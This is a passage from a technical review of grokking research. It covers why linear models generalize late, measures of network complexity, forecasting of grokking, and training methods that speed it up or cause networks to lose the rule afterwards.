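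They show that this is equivalent to a simpler problem in which every example has the same label and the inputs $x$ are pure noise. The model's output is $S\cdot x+b$, and the right solution is to let the constant $b$ outweigh the noise term. But the model can also use the noise to help fit the training data if all the training points lie on one side of some plane through the origin. In large datasets, this is almost certain if $d/N$ is above 1/2 and almost impossible if it is below.

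When $d/N$ is above 1/2, $S$ and $b$ keep growing together, so the noise keeps affecting the answers and test accuracy never reaches 100%. Below 1/2, $S$ stops growing while $b$ continues, and test accuracy approaches 100%. Just below 1/2, $S$ grows very large before it stops, so for a long time the model seems to be overfitting permanently. In runs with 40,000 examples and plain gradient descent, the delay between 90% training accuracy and 90% test accuracy rose steeply as $d/N$ approached 1/2. Test loss rose before it fell, as it had in Power and colleagues' division run.

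In toy addition, linear regression and logistic regression, the time to generalize grows without limit as the dataset shrinks towards the size at which it no longer determines the right answer. Beck and colleagues conjecture that grokking generally happens near such critical points, where physical systems also change very slowly. This would explain why Power and colleagues' networks needed so many more steps to generalize when they had slightly less data.

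Delays can also occur away from a critical point. *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* (Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan, 2026) studies linear classifiers on data with a clear gap between the classes. Late in training, the examples nearest the boundary control the constant term $b$. If one class has more of these examples than the other, $b$ moves the boundary away from its best position. The boundary returns as the other weights outgrow $b$, but they grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Halving the displacement therefore requires roughly squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

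### A proven delay with weight decay

Ridge regression is linear regression with weight decay. In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) prove that it can show every stage of grokking: the training error becomes small, the test error stays large long afterwards, and the test error finally becomes small too. They say that earlier proofs, including Lyu and colleagues', established only parts of this sequence.

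The model has more weights than training examples and starts from random weights. Training quickly corrects the weights in the directions that the examples cover. In the other directions, the training gradient is zero, so only weight decay removes the random starting values. Suppose the correct output is always zero, which is Xu and colleagues' simplest case. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.001, each step shrinks these values by 0.001%, so reducing their contribution to the test error a hundredfold takes about 230,000 steps.

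Weaker weight decay can make the delay arbitrarily long. The proof that the model eventually generalizes also requires enough examples, because weight decay can remove the random starting weights but cannot make up for missing data. The bounds hold for any target the model can represent with its fixed features. Xu and colleagues therefore argue that grokking results from particular training conditions, which can be changed, and is not an inherent failure of deep learning.

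### Irrelevant inputs and Gaussian processes

In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) looked for grokking in Gaussian processes, which predict an answer from known answers to similar inputs. Training adjusts the overall scale of the predictions and how similarity depends on distance. Validation accuracy rose well after training accuracy in two classification tasks, one of which was to compute the parity of three inputs hidden among 40.

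These models minimize the sum of an error term and a complexity term. When Miller and colleagues removed the complexity term, the delay disappeared. They propose that grokking can occur in any model whose training balances error against complexity, if it finds a complex solution first. They do not claim that this explains every case, and it does not explain the delays that Levi, Beck and their colleagues found without any complexity penalty.

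Miller and colleagues also produced grokking in linear regression, but only in an artificial set-up. They trained a model with four inputs, only one of them useful, on two data points. The model started with a weight of 0.0005 on the useful input and 0.9 on each of the others.

Their experiment with irrelevant inputs is more general. They trained a neural network with one hidden layer on six arithmetic tasks modulo 7 and added between 10 and 40 random bits to each input. The grokking delay increased roughly exponentially with the number of added bits. The extra bits give the network more ways to tell the training examples apart, and it has to learn to ignore those bits before it can generalize.

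### What carries over to deep networks

Linear models can grok even though they have no features to learn and no competing circuits. A late rise in test accuracy is therefore not enough to show that a network has discovered a rule or changed its features. Gaussian processes are a less clear case because training changes their kernel, which measures how similar two inputs are.

Features can still matter in networks that learn them, despite these results. A linear model can generalize late only if its fixed inputs are already adequate for the task, and Mohamadi and colleagues' theorem suggests that they are not for modular addition with a small training set. Something else must be slow in those networks, and feature learning is the obvious candidate. Differing convergence rates could still explain the delay, since features that are unnecessary for fitting the training data can be essential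 on new data. But the linear calculation doesn't predict how fast such features form.

Levi and colleagues' model also cannot reproduce the long rise in test loss during the division run, because without weight decay every contribution to its test loss can only shrink. Beck and colleagues' linear classifier does reproduce such a rise, so not all linear models have this limitation.

The direct tests on nonlinear networks are encouraging but modest. Some of Levi and colleagues' predictions also hold for networks with one hidden layer, including some nonlinear ones. Xu and colleagues found that settings such as weight decay affected the delay in nonlinear networks as their bounds suggest. One of their examples was a two-layer ReLU network learning to output zero. Vedantam and colleagues saw the constant term move as predicted in a deep network with a single output, trained on handwritten digits.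 These tasks are much simpler than the one Nanda and colleagues' transformer solved, which had to build its waves before it could generalize.

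## Measuring a network's complexity as it groks

Nanda and colleagues could use restricted and excluded loss to follow the rule forming during the plateau only because they knew which waves the finished network used. Measuring the network's complexity is a way to follow this process without knowing the algorithm. A network that memorizes has to store every training answer, which takes more information than storing the rule. If the training data is 20% of the addition table modulo 113, there are about 2,554 answers of 6.8 bits each, or roughly 2,200 bytes, whereas a program that adds two numbers modulo 113 takes one short line. A good measure of complexity should therefore rise during memorization and fall at generalization.

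Bertolotti and Cazzola state the assumption behind this formally as the Occam's razor hypothesis. It says that some measure $g$ ranks all the weight settings that fit the training data, so that a more complex setting always has a higher test loss:

$$g(\theta_1)>g(\theta_2)\;\Longrightarrow\;L_{\text{test}}(\theta_1)>L_{\text{test}}(\theta_2)$$

The weight norm is one candidate for $g$, but networks that grok while their norm rises are counterexamples.

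### Compressing the weights

*The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) starts from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. Here the string is the network's weights. No general method can calculate this length. But a compressed file and the program that unpacks it together reproduce the weights, so the size of the compressed file gives an upper limit.

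Compressing the saved weights directly reveals almost nothing. Much of what they contain is noise from the random start and from training, and noise doesn't compress. When the team ran the standard compression program bzip2 on the raw weights, the file size barely changed during training. So they first remove the detail that the network doesn't use:

1. Split each weight matrix into a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called a singular value, and keep only the strongest ones. Ten patterns from a 128 × 512 matrix take about 6,400 numbers to store, instead of 65,536. If this saves no space, keep the original matrix.
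2. Round every remaining number to the nearest multiple of some step size.
3. Calculate the training loss with the simplified weights, and reject them if it differs from the original loss by $\epsilon$ or more.
4. Compress the accepted weights with bzip2 and record the file size.

A search program repeats these steps with different cut-offs and step sizes and keeps the smallest file. DeMoss and colleagues report that this file is 30 to 40 times smaller than one produced by naive compression.

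The tolerance applies to the training loss rather than to accuracy, and the main experiments use a loose one, $\epsilon=1$. At a loss of 1, the network typically gives the correct answer a probability of 37%, compared with under 1% for guessing. Other tolerances changed the file sizes but not the shape of the curves.

The team trained transformers on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113, with six random starts for each. With a weight decay of 1, complexity rose as the networks memorized, peaked, and fell as they generalized. Without regularization, complexity generally stayed high and the networks never generalized.

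DeMoss and colleagues call this change in complexity the central mechanism of grokking, but their curves show only that the two happen together. The networks whose complexity fell and those whose complexity stayed high differed in their use of weight decay, which could cause both the fall and the generalization. Networks that grok without weight decay, such as those Prieto and colleagues trained with StableMax, would be a better test of the claim.

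The curves also depend on how well the method compresses. When the team used rounding alone, the files were about twice as large, and the rise and fall did not show up in the networks trained with weight decay on addition and subtraction. A flat curve may therefore mean only that the compression is too crude.

### A penalty on complexity

The team also built a regularizer from the same idea. They divide a matrix's singular values by their sum to get shares $\bar\sigma_i$ and calculate the spectral entropy:

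$$H=-\sum_i\bar\sigma_i\ln\bar\sigma_i$$

The effective rank, $e^H$, is roughly the number of patterns that matter. Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. If one value makes up 97% of the total and the other three make up 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2.

DeMoss and colleagues added 0.1 times the entropy to the loss and kept the weight decay. They also added random noise to the weights in every forward pass, which stops the network from storing information in the weights' last digits. These networks grokked and ended with the lowest effective rank and the smallest files. They say the regularizer causes grokking, but weight decay alone already caused it on these tasks, so the runs are better evidence that the penalty makes the final network simpler.

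Low complexity can in principle guarantee good performance on new data. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{test error}\le\text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{K+2\log K+\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $K$ is the complexity and $n$ the number of training examples. The guarantee is useless if the square root exceeds 1, so for addition $K$ has to be below about 5,100 bits (640 bytes). None of the networks compressed that far, including those with perfect test accuracy. The rule for addition would easily fit in 640 bytes, so either the networks store it wastefully or the compression method cannot find a short description of it.

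### Counting linear mappings

Other measures are based on the function a network computes instead of the size of its weights. A ReLU neuron is either on or off for a given input. The network is a single linear function across all inputs that switch on the same neurons. A network that treats many training examples as special cases should need many linear functions.

In *Grokking as Compression*, Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023) estimate how many linear mappings a network uses. Their measure, the linear mapping number, also works for smooth activation functions. They take two inputs and run the network on 21 evenly spaced points along the line between them. For each output, they calculate $r^2$, the squared correlation between the output and the position on the line. It is 1 if the output changes in a straight line and 0 if the output rises and falls symmetrically. The average $r^2$ over all outputs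 is the linear connectivity of the two inputs.

Doing this for every pair of inputs gives a matrix. Its eigenvalues, taken as absolute values and divided by their sum, are the shares $\tilde\lambda_i$ in

$$\text{LMN}=2^{S},\qquad S=-\sum_i\tilde\lambda_i\log_2\tilde\lambda_i$$

If the inputs form three equal groups, with perfect connectivity inside each group and none between groups, three shares equal 1/3 and the rest are zero, so the linear mapping number is 3. The amount of computation grows with the square of the number of inputs. Addition modulo 31 has only 961 possible inputs, but they form 461,280 pairs.

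The team trained three-layer networks on this addition task, on rearrangements of four objects, and on XOR, which compares two five-digit binary numbers digit by digit. The addition network had memorized its training data by about step 200 and generalized by about step 7,600. Between those steps, the linear mapping number fell steadily, nearly in proportion to the test loss. The weight norm's relationship to test loss was more complicated.

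The steady fall appeared only when Liu and colleagues measured from the first hidden layer to the output. The number levelled off soon after memorization when they started from the embeddings or the second hidden layer, so anyone using the measure on a new network would need to know which layer to start from.

On XOR, the measured complexity rose again after the network had generalized, then fell, with turning points at 15 and 20. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network was switching between two correct methods. For each of the five digits, it can handle four cases separately, or three if it treats (0,1) and (1,0) alike. These methods give totals of 20 and 15, which match the turning points, but the team did not examine the weights to check this explanation.

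### Boundaries near the data

Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, count the boundaries between linear regions close to individual data points. They usually take 50 points around each data point, by stepping 0.005 both ways along 25 perpendicular directions, and pass them through the network. If a neuron's input is positive for some of these points and negative for others, the boundary where that neuron switches on runs through the neighbourhood. The local complexity is the number of such neurons across all layers.

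The count is approximate because each layer distorts the neighbourhood. On a small network trained on handwritten digits, it followed the same trend as an exact calculation. Computing it for 1,000 images on a ResNet18, a standard image network, takes about 28 seconds on one graphics card.

Local complexity usually fell at first, then rose until the network fitted its training data, and later fell again. During the second fall, which Humayun and colleagues call region migration, the boundaries move away from the data and gather where the network's answer changes from one class to another. When a network with enlarged starting weights was trained on digits, this fall began before the late improvement in test accuracy. Region migration also accompanied grokking in a transformer trained on modular addition. They acknowledge that they have no theory of why region migration happens so late.

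### Delayed robustness

Image classifiers with standard starting weights don't usually grok, so the team looked for a delay in accuracy on adversarial examples instead of ordinary test accuracy. Adversarial examples are inputs with small changes calculated to cause a wrong answer, and the team made new ones throughout training.

A ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 began to resist these attacks after about 10,000 steps, when its ordinary test accuracy had levelled off. By 200,000 steps, it was almost as accurate on adversarial examples as on ordinary test images. Humayun and colleagues found this delayed robustness in networks trained on handwritten digits, CIFAR-100 and the Imagenette photographs, and in a language model trained on Shakespeare. Wider and deeper networks, and those trained on more data, became robust sooner. Training on more randomly labelled digits postponed region migration.

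The "always" in the title is too strong. Batch normalization removed or greatly postponed delayed robustness in the CIFAR-10 networks, and Humayun and colleagues themselves say that nearly all modern high-performing networks use batch normalization. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) reports that attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings had so far failed. Delayed robustness doesn't contradict that, since ordinary test accuracy in these image runs rose without a long delay.

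*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) again found delayed robustness, this time using AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks. The paper traces region migration to massive activations, a few values inside a network that grow far larger than the rest and push the data away from the boundaries. In a GPT-style model, setting the four largest to zero raised local complexity from 11.65 to 43.09 and cut the share of predictions that survived an attack from 59% to 2%. Zeroing four random values changed little. But zeroing the four largest also cut ordinary accuracy from 63% to 26%, so some of the lost robustness may reflect general damage to the network.

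### Synergy between neurons

Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, measure how neurons share information. Several neurons are redundant if they carry the same information and synergistic if they carry information together that none carries alone. The O-information of $n$ variables compares the two:

$$\Omega=(n-2)H(Z)+\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left[H(Z_j)-H(Z_{-j})\right]$$

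$H$ is the entropy, which measures unpredictability in bits, and $Z_{-j}$ means all the variables except $Z_j$. A positive value means that redundancy dominates, as with three copies of one coin toss, which give $1+3(1-1)=1$. A negative value means that synergy dominates. For example, two separate tosses and a third variable that records whether they match give $2+3(1-2)=-1$, because any two of these variables determine the third, but one alone gives no information about another.

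The team trained a network with 250 hidden neurons on 40% of the addition table modulo 97. They sorted the neurons into ten groups by similarity of activity and calculated $\Omega$ for all 1,013 combinations of two or more groups. They used the lowest value as their measure of synergy and the highest as their measure of redundancy.

With a weight decay of 0.1, synergy peaked early, dropped while the network overfitted, rose again and then declined as test accuracy improved. With a weight decay of 2, synergy had one larger peak and the delay before generalization was shorter. At 10 and 50, synergy stayed lower and the networks did not grok. Clauw and colleagues suggest that an early peak predicts grokking, but say this needs more models and statistical tests. Four values of weight decay are too few to separate the effect of the peak from the effect of weight decay, and the peak doesn't indicate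 when the network will generalize.

The measure has problems too. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, point out that O-information gives only the net balance of synergy and redundancy, so high levels of both can cancel out. Clauw and colleagues also estimate entropy by rescaling the variables and treating them as jointly Gaussian, which captures only pairwise correlations. In the example of the two tosses and their match, every pairwise correlation is zero, so this estimate would miss the synergy completely.

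### How the measures compare

None of the four measures requires test answers or a known algorithm.

| Measure | What it needs | When it changes | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed size | All weights; training examples with answers | Peaks at memorization, falls with the rise in test accuracy | Four operations modulo 113 |
| Linear mapping number | Activity from a chosen layer to the output; inputs only | Falls during the plateau, along with test loss | Addition modulo 31, rearrangements of four objects, XOR |
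| Local complexity | Inputs to every neuron; data points without answers | Second fall starts before late gains in test accuracy or robustness | Modular addition, images, Shakespeare text |
| Synergy | Activity of hidden neurons; inputs only | Early peak before test accuracy rises, decline during the rise | Addition modulo 97 |

Other researchers use the local learning coefficient or heavy-tail measures of weight matrices. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, found that one sign of simplification, a fall in the effective rank of the embeddings, continued for at least 10,000 steps after networks had grokked.

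### Early warnings on new runs

A measure that changes before test accuracy does in a finished experiment may still be useless for predicting grokking. Researchers have to decide beforehand what value of the measure will count as a prediction, then test it on new runs, including some that never generalize, to measure the false alarm rate.

*ILDR* (2026) argues that the weight norm usually changes too late to warn of grokking, and instead measures how clearly a network's internal representations separate the classes. Truong also describes a measure by Sivasankar, based on the waves in modular addition, that reached its final level an average of about 1,700 steps before grokking, but this measure relies on the known algorithm for that task.

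*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) uses the commutator defect, which measures how much the result of two training updates depends on their order. The defect counts as a warning when it exceeds both 20 and ten times its starting level. The study took this rule from earlier work and applied it to two new tasks, SCAN, which turns commands into actions, and Dyck, which involves matching brackets. Reusing a fixed rule is a fairer test than choosing a new threshold for each task, but crossing the threshold does not by itself show when the network will generalize.

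*Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) tests its detector on held-out random starts and reports false alarms as well as lead times. The test contained five runs that grokked and 12 that didn't, so missing one grokking run lowers the detection rate by 20 percentage points. The lead time also depends on the chosen threshold.

The most demanding test is *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), which uses 466 grokking runs on modular arithmetic and handwritten digits. On digits, a forecaster that combined several signals gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, or 60% of the delay, on random starts not used to build it. It also worked on new runs, with a median warning of 18,000 steps. Some of these runs held the weight norm at a value Howe had not used before. He had registered his predictions for the new runs beforehand, though in his own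 public repository rather than with a third party.

Changes to the training method made forecasting harder. Howe built one version of the forecaster from standard runs only and tested it on runs in which he had controlled the weight norm or the features. Its warning time collapsed because his changes disrupted the signals it used to avoid false alarms. A simpler signal, which he calls the content probe, still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of warning on these runs, but it is more prone to false alarms. A forecaster that combined a signal of this kind with a range of weight norms fixed in advance gave 12,400 steps of warning, or 53% of the delay, and missed no run that generalized.

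Thresholds fitted on digits did not work on arithmetic, and vice versa. On arithmetic, no forecaster kept false alarms to 5%, because some networks that never generalized showed stronger signs of progress than networks that were about to generalize. Another signal, which needed no labels, had seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but in a confirmation test it mainly detected Howe's changes to training.

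So there is some evidence of advance warning on new grokking runs, but only for handwritten digits. Warnings can still work after a change of training method if the forecaster doesn't depend on signals that the change disrupts. Even on digits, these forecasters give a warning but don't predict when the network will generalize. Howe did predict the timing of a different event, the formation of induction heads, which are attention heads that help a language model continue repeated text. His rule gave a 300-step window for each run, and induction heads formed within it in 19 of 20 new runs across two new set-ups. The rule relied on an already known circuit that forms shortly before induction heads do.

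## Speeding up, causing and preventing grokking

Researchers can use a forecast to decide whether to keep waiting for a network to generalize, but several teams have tried to shorten the wait. Their methods also test explanations of grokking, because changing a supposed cause should change the delay.

### Amplifying slow gradients

The best-known method for speeding up grokking is *Grokfast* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2024). It treats each weight's gradients over training as a signal with a fast part, which changes from batch to batch, and a slow part, which persists over many steps. Because networks that grok memorize quickly and generalize slowly, the team assumed that the fast part drives memorization and the slow part drives generalization.

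To strengthen the slow part, they add a multiple of the average of the last $w$ gradients to the current gradient $g_t$:

$$\hat g_t=g_t+\frac{\lambda}{w}\sum_{i=0}^{w-1}g_{t-i}$$

The fast part largely cancels in the average. The best settings they found were $\lambda=5$ and $w=100$.

Suppose a weight's gradient alternates between 1.1 and −0.9. Its fast part swings between 1 and −1, and its slow part is a steady 0.1. The average of the last 100 gradients is 0.1, so Grokfast adds 0.5 at each step. The first gradient becomes 1.6 and the second −0.4. Their sum is 1.2 instead of 0.2, so plain gradient descent would move the weight six times as far. Adam divides by the typical gradient size, but that size grows only from about 1.0 to 1.2, so most of the gain remains.

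Storing 100 past gradients for every weight takes a lot of memory. A second version stores a single running average, $\mu_t=\alpha\mu_{t-1}+(1-\alpha)g_t$, and adds $\lambda\mu_t$ to the gradient. Lee and colleagues compared both versions with ordinary Adam on multiplication modulo 97, using a two-layer transformer:

| Method | Weight decay | Steps to 95% validation accuracy | Time | Graphics memory |
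|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 0 | 39,890 | 5,984 s | 290 MB |
| 100 stored gradients | 0 | 2,940 | – | – |
| 100 stored gradients | 0.01 | 790 | 292 s | 458 MB |
| Running average | 0.005 | 910 | 137 s | 294 MB |

The often-quoted speed-up of 50 times compares the first and third rows, so it reflects Grokfast combined with weight decay. Grokfast alone gave a speed-up of 13.6 times. Weight decay of 0.01 alone made training unstable, so the two work better together than either does alone. The table doesn't show how much the results vary across random starts.

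Training on the slow part of the gradient alone never converged, so the fast part is not simply harmful. Starting Grokfast only after memorization, at step 500, worked better than using it throughout. Without weight decay, this cut the time to generalization to 1,920 steps.

The team also tested the running-average version on handwritten digits, molecules and film reviews, with the enlarged starting weights that *Omnigrok* used to produce grokking. On digits, the number of steps needed to reach a threshold validation accuracy fell from 44,022 to 2,001, and final accuracy rose from 89.8% to 91.2%. (The paper gives the threshold as 95%, but both runs ended below that, so it must have been lower.) The lowest validation loss on molecules roughly halved, and the best accuracy on reviews rose from 84% to 90%. These results don't show that Grokfast helps networks with ordinary starting weights.

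### Choosing a fair baseline

Howe (2026) found a much smaller speed-up in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, which compared Grokfast with a baseline that already had a weight decay of 1. On addition modulo 97, all five Grokfast runs generalized, but the median run took 77% as long as its baseline, a speed-up of about 1.3 times. The replication was not exact, because Howe used the whole training set for each gradient, which left no batch-to-batch noise to filter out, and did not tune Grokfast for the task.

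A large speed-up over a badly tuned run may only show that the run's settings caused the delay. Manir and Rupa first estimated that a transformer's grokking delay was 2.18 times as long as an MLP's. After they corrected the transformer's weight decay and learning rate, the ratio fell to 1.11, with five random starts for each network.

Changing the settings can even reverse which method does better. In one set-up, the delay for MLPs with GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, was less than a quarter of the delay for ReLU networks. In another set-up from the same study, two of five ReLU networks generalized and none of the GELU networks did. A fair test therefore has to tune both methods and should ideally report how many runs fail.

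### Limiting activations and weights

After memorization, a network can keep enlarging its logits by lengthening its hidden activations, the lists of numbers that pass between layers. Tiwari, Chauhan and Singh (2026), in *Radial Suppression Accelerates Algorithmic Generalization*, discourage this with an extra term in the loss. For a list $h$ of $d$ activations, the term is

$$\frac{\lambda}{d}\left(\|h\|-\sqrt d\right)^2$$

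The penalty is zero when the average squared activation is 1. For four activations, the target length is 2, so the list (3, 3, 3, 3), with a length of 6, adds $4\lambda$ to the loss.

| Network and task | Baseline | Time without the term | Time with the term | Speed-up | Random starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, arithmetic modulo 97 | Weight decay 0.1 | 15,540 epochs | 2,460 epochs | 6.3 | 5 |
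| Transformer, arithmetic modulo 97 | Strong weight decay | 8,000 epochs | 5,200 epochs | 1.5 | 5 |
| nanoGPT, three-digit addition | Same model, no extra term | 22,500 steps | 9,800 steps | 2.3 | 3 |

MLPs with a weight decay of 0.001 never generalized, so using them as the baseline would have made the speed-up look unlimited.

The results agree with Prieto and colleagues' view that logit growth delays generalization. But a simpler penalty on the squared activations, without a target length, took about 15,000 epochs, hardly better than weight decay. So smaller activations alone don't explain the gain. The target length may matter, or the team may have tuned the two penalties unequally.

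*Omnigrok* held the weight norm fixed in a transformer. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) extends that experiment on modular addition, using 12 to 16 random starts. After every step, the training program rescales the weights to a chosen multiple $\rho$ of the critical norm, which is the norm when a network reaches 90% test accuracy. According to Howe, the time to generalize grows roughly as $e^{7.5\rho}$, so increasing $\rho$ by 0.1 about doubles it. Because the norm stays constant, the extra time cannot be spent waiting for weight decay to shrink the weights, so networks with larger weights must learn the rule more slowly.

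### Supplying the right features

If slow feature learning causes the delay, pushing a network towards the right features should shorten it. Howe tested this with one-layer transformers that learned addition modulo 97 from 30% of the table. He added a second loss that pulls together the hidden representations of examples in the same group and pushes different groups apart. The baseline used neither this loss nor any control of the norm.

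| Training condition | Runs that generalized within 50,000 epochs |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 of 10 |
| Groups with the same sum, $a+b$ | 22 of 30 |
| Groups with the same difference, $a-b$ | 14 of 15 |
| Random groups | 0 of 20 |
| No groups, but the weight norm of a same-sum run | 0 of 15 |

Grouping by difference does little harm because differences require the same waves as sums. Networks can learn random groups only by memorizing them. Howe's companion paper, *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (2026), tested groups based on the size of the numbers, which waves cannot easily represent. Only one of 15 runs generalized.

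Grouping by sum did not reliably save time. The best run generalized after 2,000 epochs, compared with 5,500 for the baseline with the same random start. At the highest strength, the median run took 80% as long as its baseline, but at the two lower strengths it took longer. The extra loss also doubled or tripled the weight norm. When Howe held the norm at 45, all ten runs generalized, and the median speed-up was 8.6-fold.

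That speed-up seems to come from the norm. *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* reports that networks without groups generalized as quickly as those with groups when their norm was held near 45, with three random starts for each norm tested. That value was close to the baseline's norm after grokking, so choosing it required a finished run or a search. On multiplication, using groups and a fixed norm together reduced the median time to generalize from 19,700 to 2,250 epochs, with five random starts.

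Howe concludes that the delay is the time a network takes to form the right representation. His experiments show that placing the wrong demands on a network can block generalization. But the random groups force the network to memorize something unrelated to the task, which ordinary training does not do, so the experiments are weaker evidence about what causes the usual delay.

Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Grok for You*, supplied features more directly. They trained networks on 25% of the addition table modulo 113 with four kinds of embedding. When the embeddings were suitable sines and cosines, training and test accuracy rose together. Binary digits also led to steady progress. Networks grokked when each number had its own input or when the embeddings came from an OpenAI text model.

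These results support the idea that useful features form slowly, but they are evidence against the lazy regime being the only cause. The neural tangent kernel changed similarly with all four embeddings, and tuning the scale of the initial weights did not remove grokking.

Because suitable embeddings are usually unknown, the team's method, GrokTransfer, gets them from a smaller network. It trains the small network until it begins to generalize, then uses its embeddings to start the large one. An eight-layer transformer learned modular addition in 74 seconds this way, including 3 seconds for the small network, compared with 393 seconds from scratch. That is about 5.3 times as fast, but each time is a single figure, with no spread given across random starts. In a separate test on a two-layer transformer, the delay between reaching 95% training accuracy and 95% test accuracy was 46 epochs with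 GrokTransfer and 1,119 with Grokfast.

The embeddings helped only if the small network had started to generalize. GrokTransfer therefore moves most of the wait to this small network, which takes little compute to train.

### Evening out the updates

Each update to a weight matrix is a sum of simple patterns with different strengths, and the optimizer Muon makes those strengths approximately equal. If two patterns have strengths of 10 and 0.1, gradient descent moves the weights 100 times as far along the first, while Muon moves them about equally far along both. This should make grokking networks generalize sooner if they generalize late because the weights converge slowly along some patterns. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* argues that such uneven speeds can cause grokking and proposes another way to equalize them.

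Tveit, Remseth and Skogvold (2025), in *Muon Optimizer Accelerates Grokking*, compared the Muon and AdamW optimizers on small tasks, mostly modular arithmetic. Networks reached 95% validation accuracy after an average of 103 epochs with Muon and 153 with AdamW, a speed-up of about 1.5 times. The averages are over the tasks, three versions of the softmax and an unspecified number of random starts.

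Wang (2026), in *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking*, separately tested Muon's two components, which are equalizing the strengths and scaling the update to suit the matrix's shape. On addition modulo 97, averaged over five random starts, full Muon took 1,856 steps to reach 95% accuracy, equalizing alone took 1,744, scaling alone took 3,088 and AdamW took 2,372. Equalizing therefore accounts for the speedup, which is only about 1.3 times for full Muon. On subtraction, full Muon was slower than AdamW and one of its five runs failed.

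The ranking can also depend on whether a network has to stay accurate. Muon normally equalizes the strengths with five rounds of calculation. A one-round version first reached 95% accuracy after 1,395 steps, versus 1,750 for the standard version. But six of the one-round version's eight runs then lost accuracy, which never happened with the standard version, and it took 3,800 steps to reach 95% and stay there.

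*Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026) reports median times of 5,400 steps for Muon and 8,300 for AdamW over five random starts. Muon's times varied only from 5,300 to 5,400 steps, while AdamW's ranged from 4,000 to 11,700. The study also tried faster AdamW settings than the ones in this comparison, but with the fastest, all five runs ended near chance level, so choosing a baseline by speed alone would have been misleading.

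### Data that change, and larger models

A network trained on early data sometimes does worse on later data than a new network would, a problem called primacy bias. Lyle and colleagues conjecture that it resembles grokking, because in both cases the network has to replace unsuitable features. These features come from random initialization in grokking and from training on earlier data in primacy bias. Methods that speed up grokking might therefore help networks adapt to new data.

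Their method keeps the weight norm fixed and periodically raises the learning rate, either on a schedule or when the loss indicates that the data have changed. This let the team trigger grokking at any point in training. They also report better generalization in image classifiers whose training set grows over time, and in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. The increase has to be temporary because networks need small steps to make their final adjustments. These results make the comparison with grokking plausible, but a higher learning rate could help for different reasons in each case.

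None of these studies shows that a method shortens the grokking delay in large-scale training. Tiwari and colleagues' nanoGPT has about 10 million parameters. Xu, Ni and colleagues' eight-layer transformer has about 13 million, based on the dimensions they give, although they describe it as comparable to GPT-2 small, which has 124 million. Engineers use Muon to train language models, but its success there doesn't show that it works by shortening a grokking delay.

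The table lists the main settings that affect the delay and the explanation that each one favours. Several fit more than one explanation.

| Change to training | Effect on the delay | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Less training data, above the minimum needed | Lengthens it | Circuit efficiency or differing convergence rates |
| Larger starting weights | Lengthens it | Weight norm or slow feature learning |
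| Larger output scale | Lengthens it | Slow feature learning |
| More irrelevant input bits | Lengthens it | Easier memorization |
| More weight decay, up to a limit | Shortens it | Weight norm or circuit efficiency |
| Fixed, suitably low weight norm | Shortens it greatly | Weight norm or effective learning rate |
| Penalty on long activations | Shortens it | Logit growth |
| Amplified slow gradients | Shortens it, by an amount that depends on the baseline | Differing convergence rates |
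| Equalized updates (Muon) | Shortens it slightly on addition and multiplication | Differing convergence rates |
| Gradient without its scaling direction (⊥Grad) | Removed it on subtraction | Logit growth or effective learning rate |
| Embeddings made of suitable waves | Removes it | Slow feature learning |
| Embeddings from a smaller network | Nearly removes it in the larger network | Slow feature learning |
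| 32-bit softmax without weight decay, on little data | Can prevent generalization | Rounding errors |

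## Networks that lose the rule after grokking

Most grokking experiments end soon after test accuracy rises, so they don't show whether it would stay high, though there are some reasons to expect that it would. The circuit-efficiency theory implies that weight decay should keep favouring the rule, and Varma and colleagues saw grokked networks lose it only when training continued on a smaller dataset. Bertolotti and Cazzola also describe Kozyrev's proposal that noise in training moves a network towards flatter regions of the loss landscape, where networks tend to generalize better. A network that reached such a region should tend to stay there.

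In *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, Prakash and Martin (2025) kept training a network on the same data for about ten times as long as it took to reach its best test accuracy, and the network lost much of that accuracy. They call this loss anti-grokking.

### Ten million steps on 1,000 digits

The network had three layers, with 200 ReLU neurons in each hidden layer. Prakash and Martin trained it on 1,000 MNIST images, 100 of each digit, after multiplying its initial weights by eight, much as in *Omnigrok*. They used AdamW with a learning rate of 0.0005, squared-error loss and no weight decay. The run lasted ten million steps with batches of 200 images, or two million passes through the training data.

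Test accuracy rose rapidly after about 100,000 steps and peaked at around one million. By the end of the run it had fallen to about 50%, while training accuracy was still 100%. Guessing would give 10%, so the network had kept part of what it had learned.

A weight decay of 0.01 prevented most of the loss in test accuracy, which stayed close to its peak after a slight drop. At this learning rate, even this small weight decay would shrink an otherwise unchanged weight by 63% every 200,000 steps, and the run was 50 times that long.

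### Addition and invented facts

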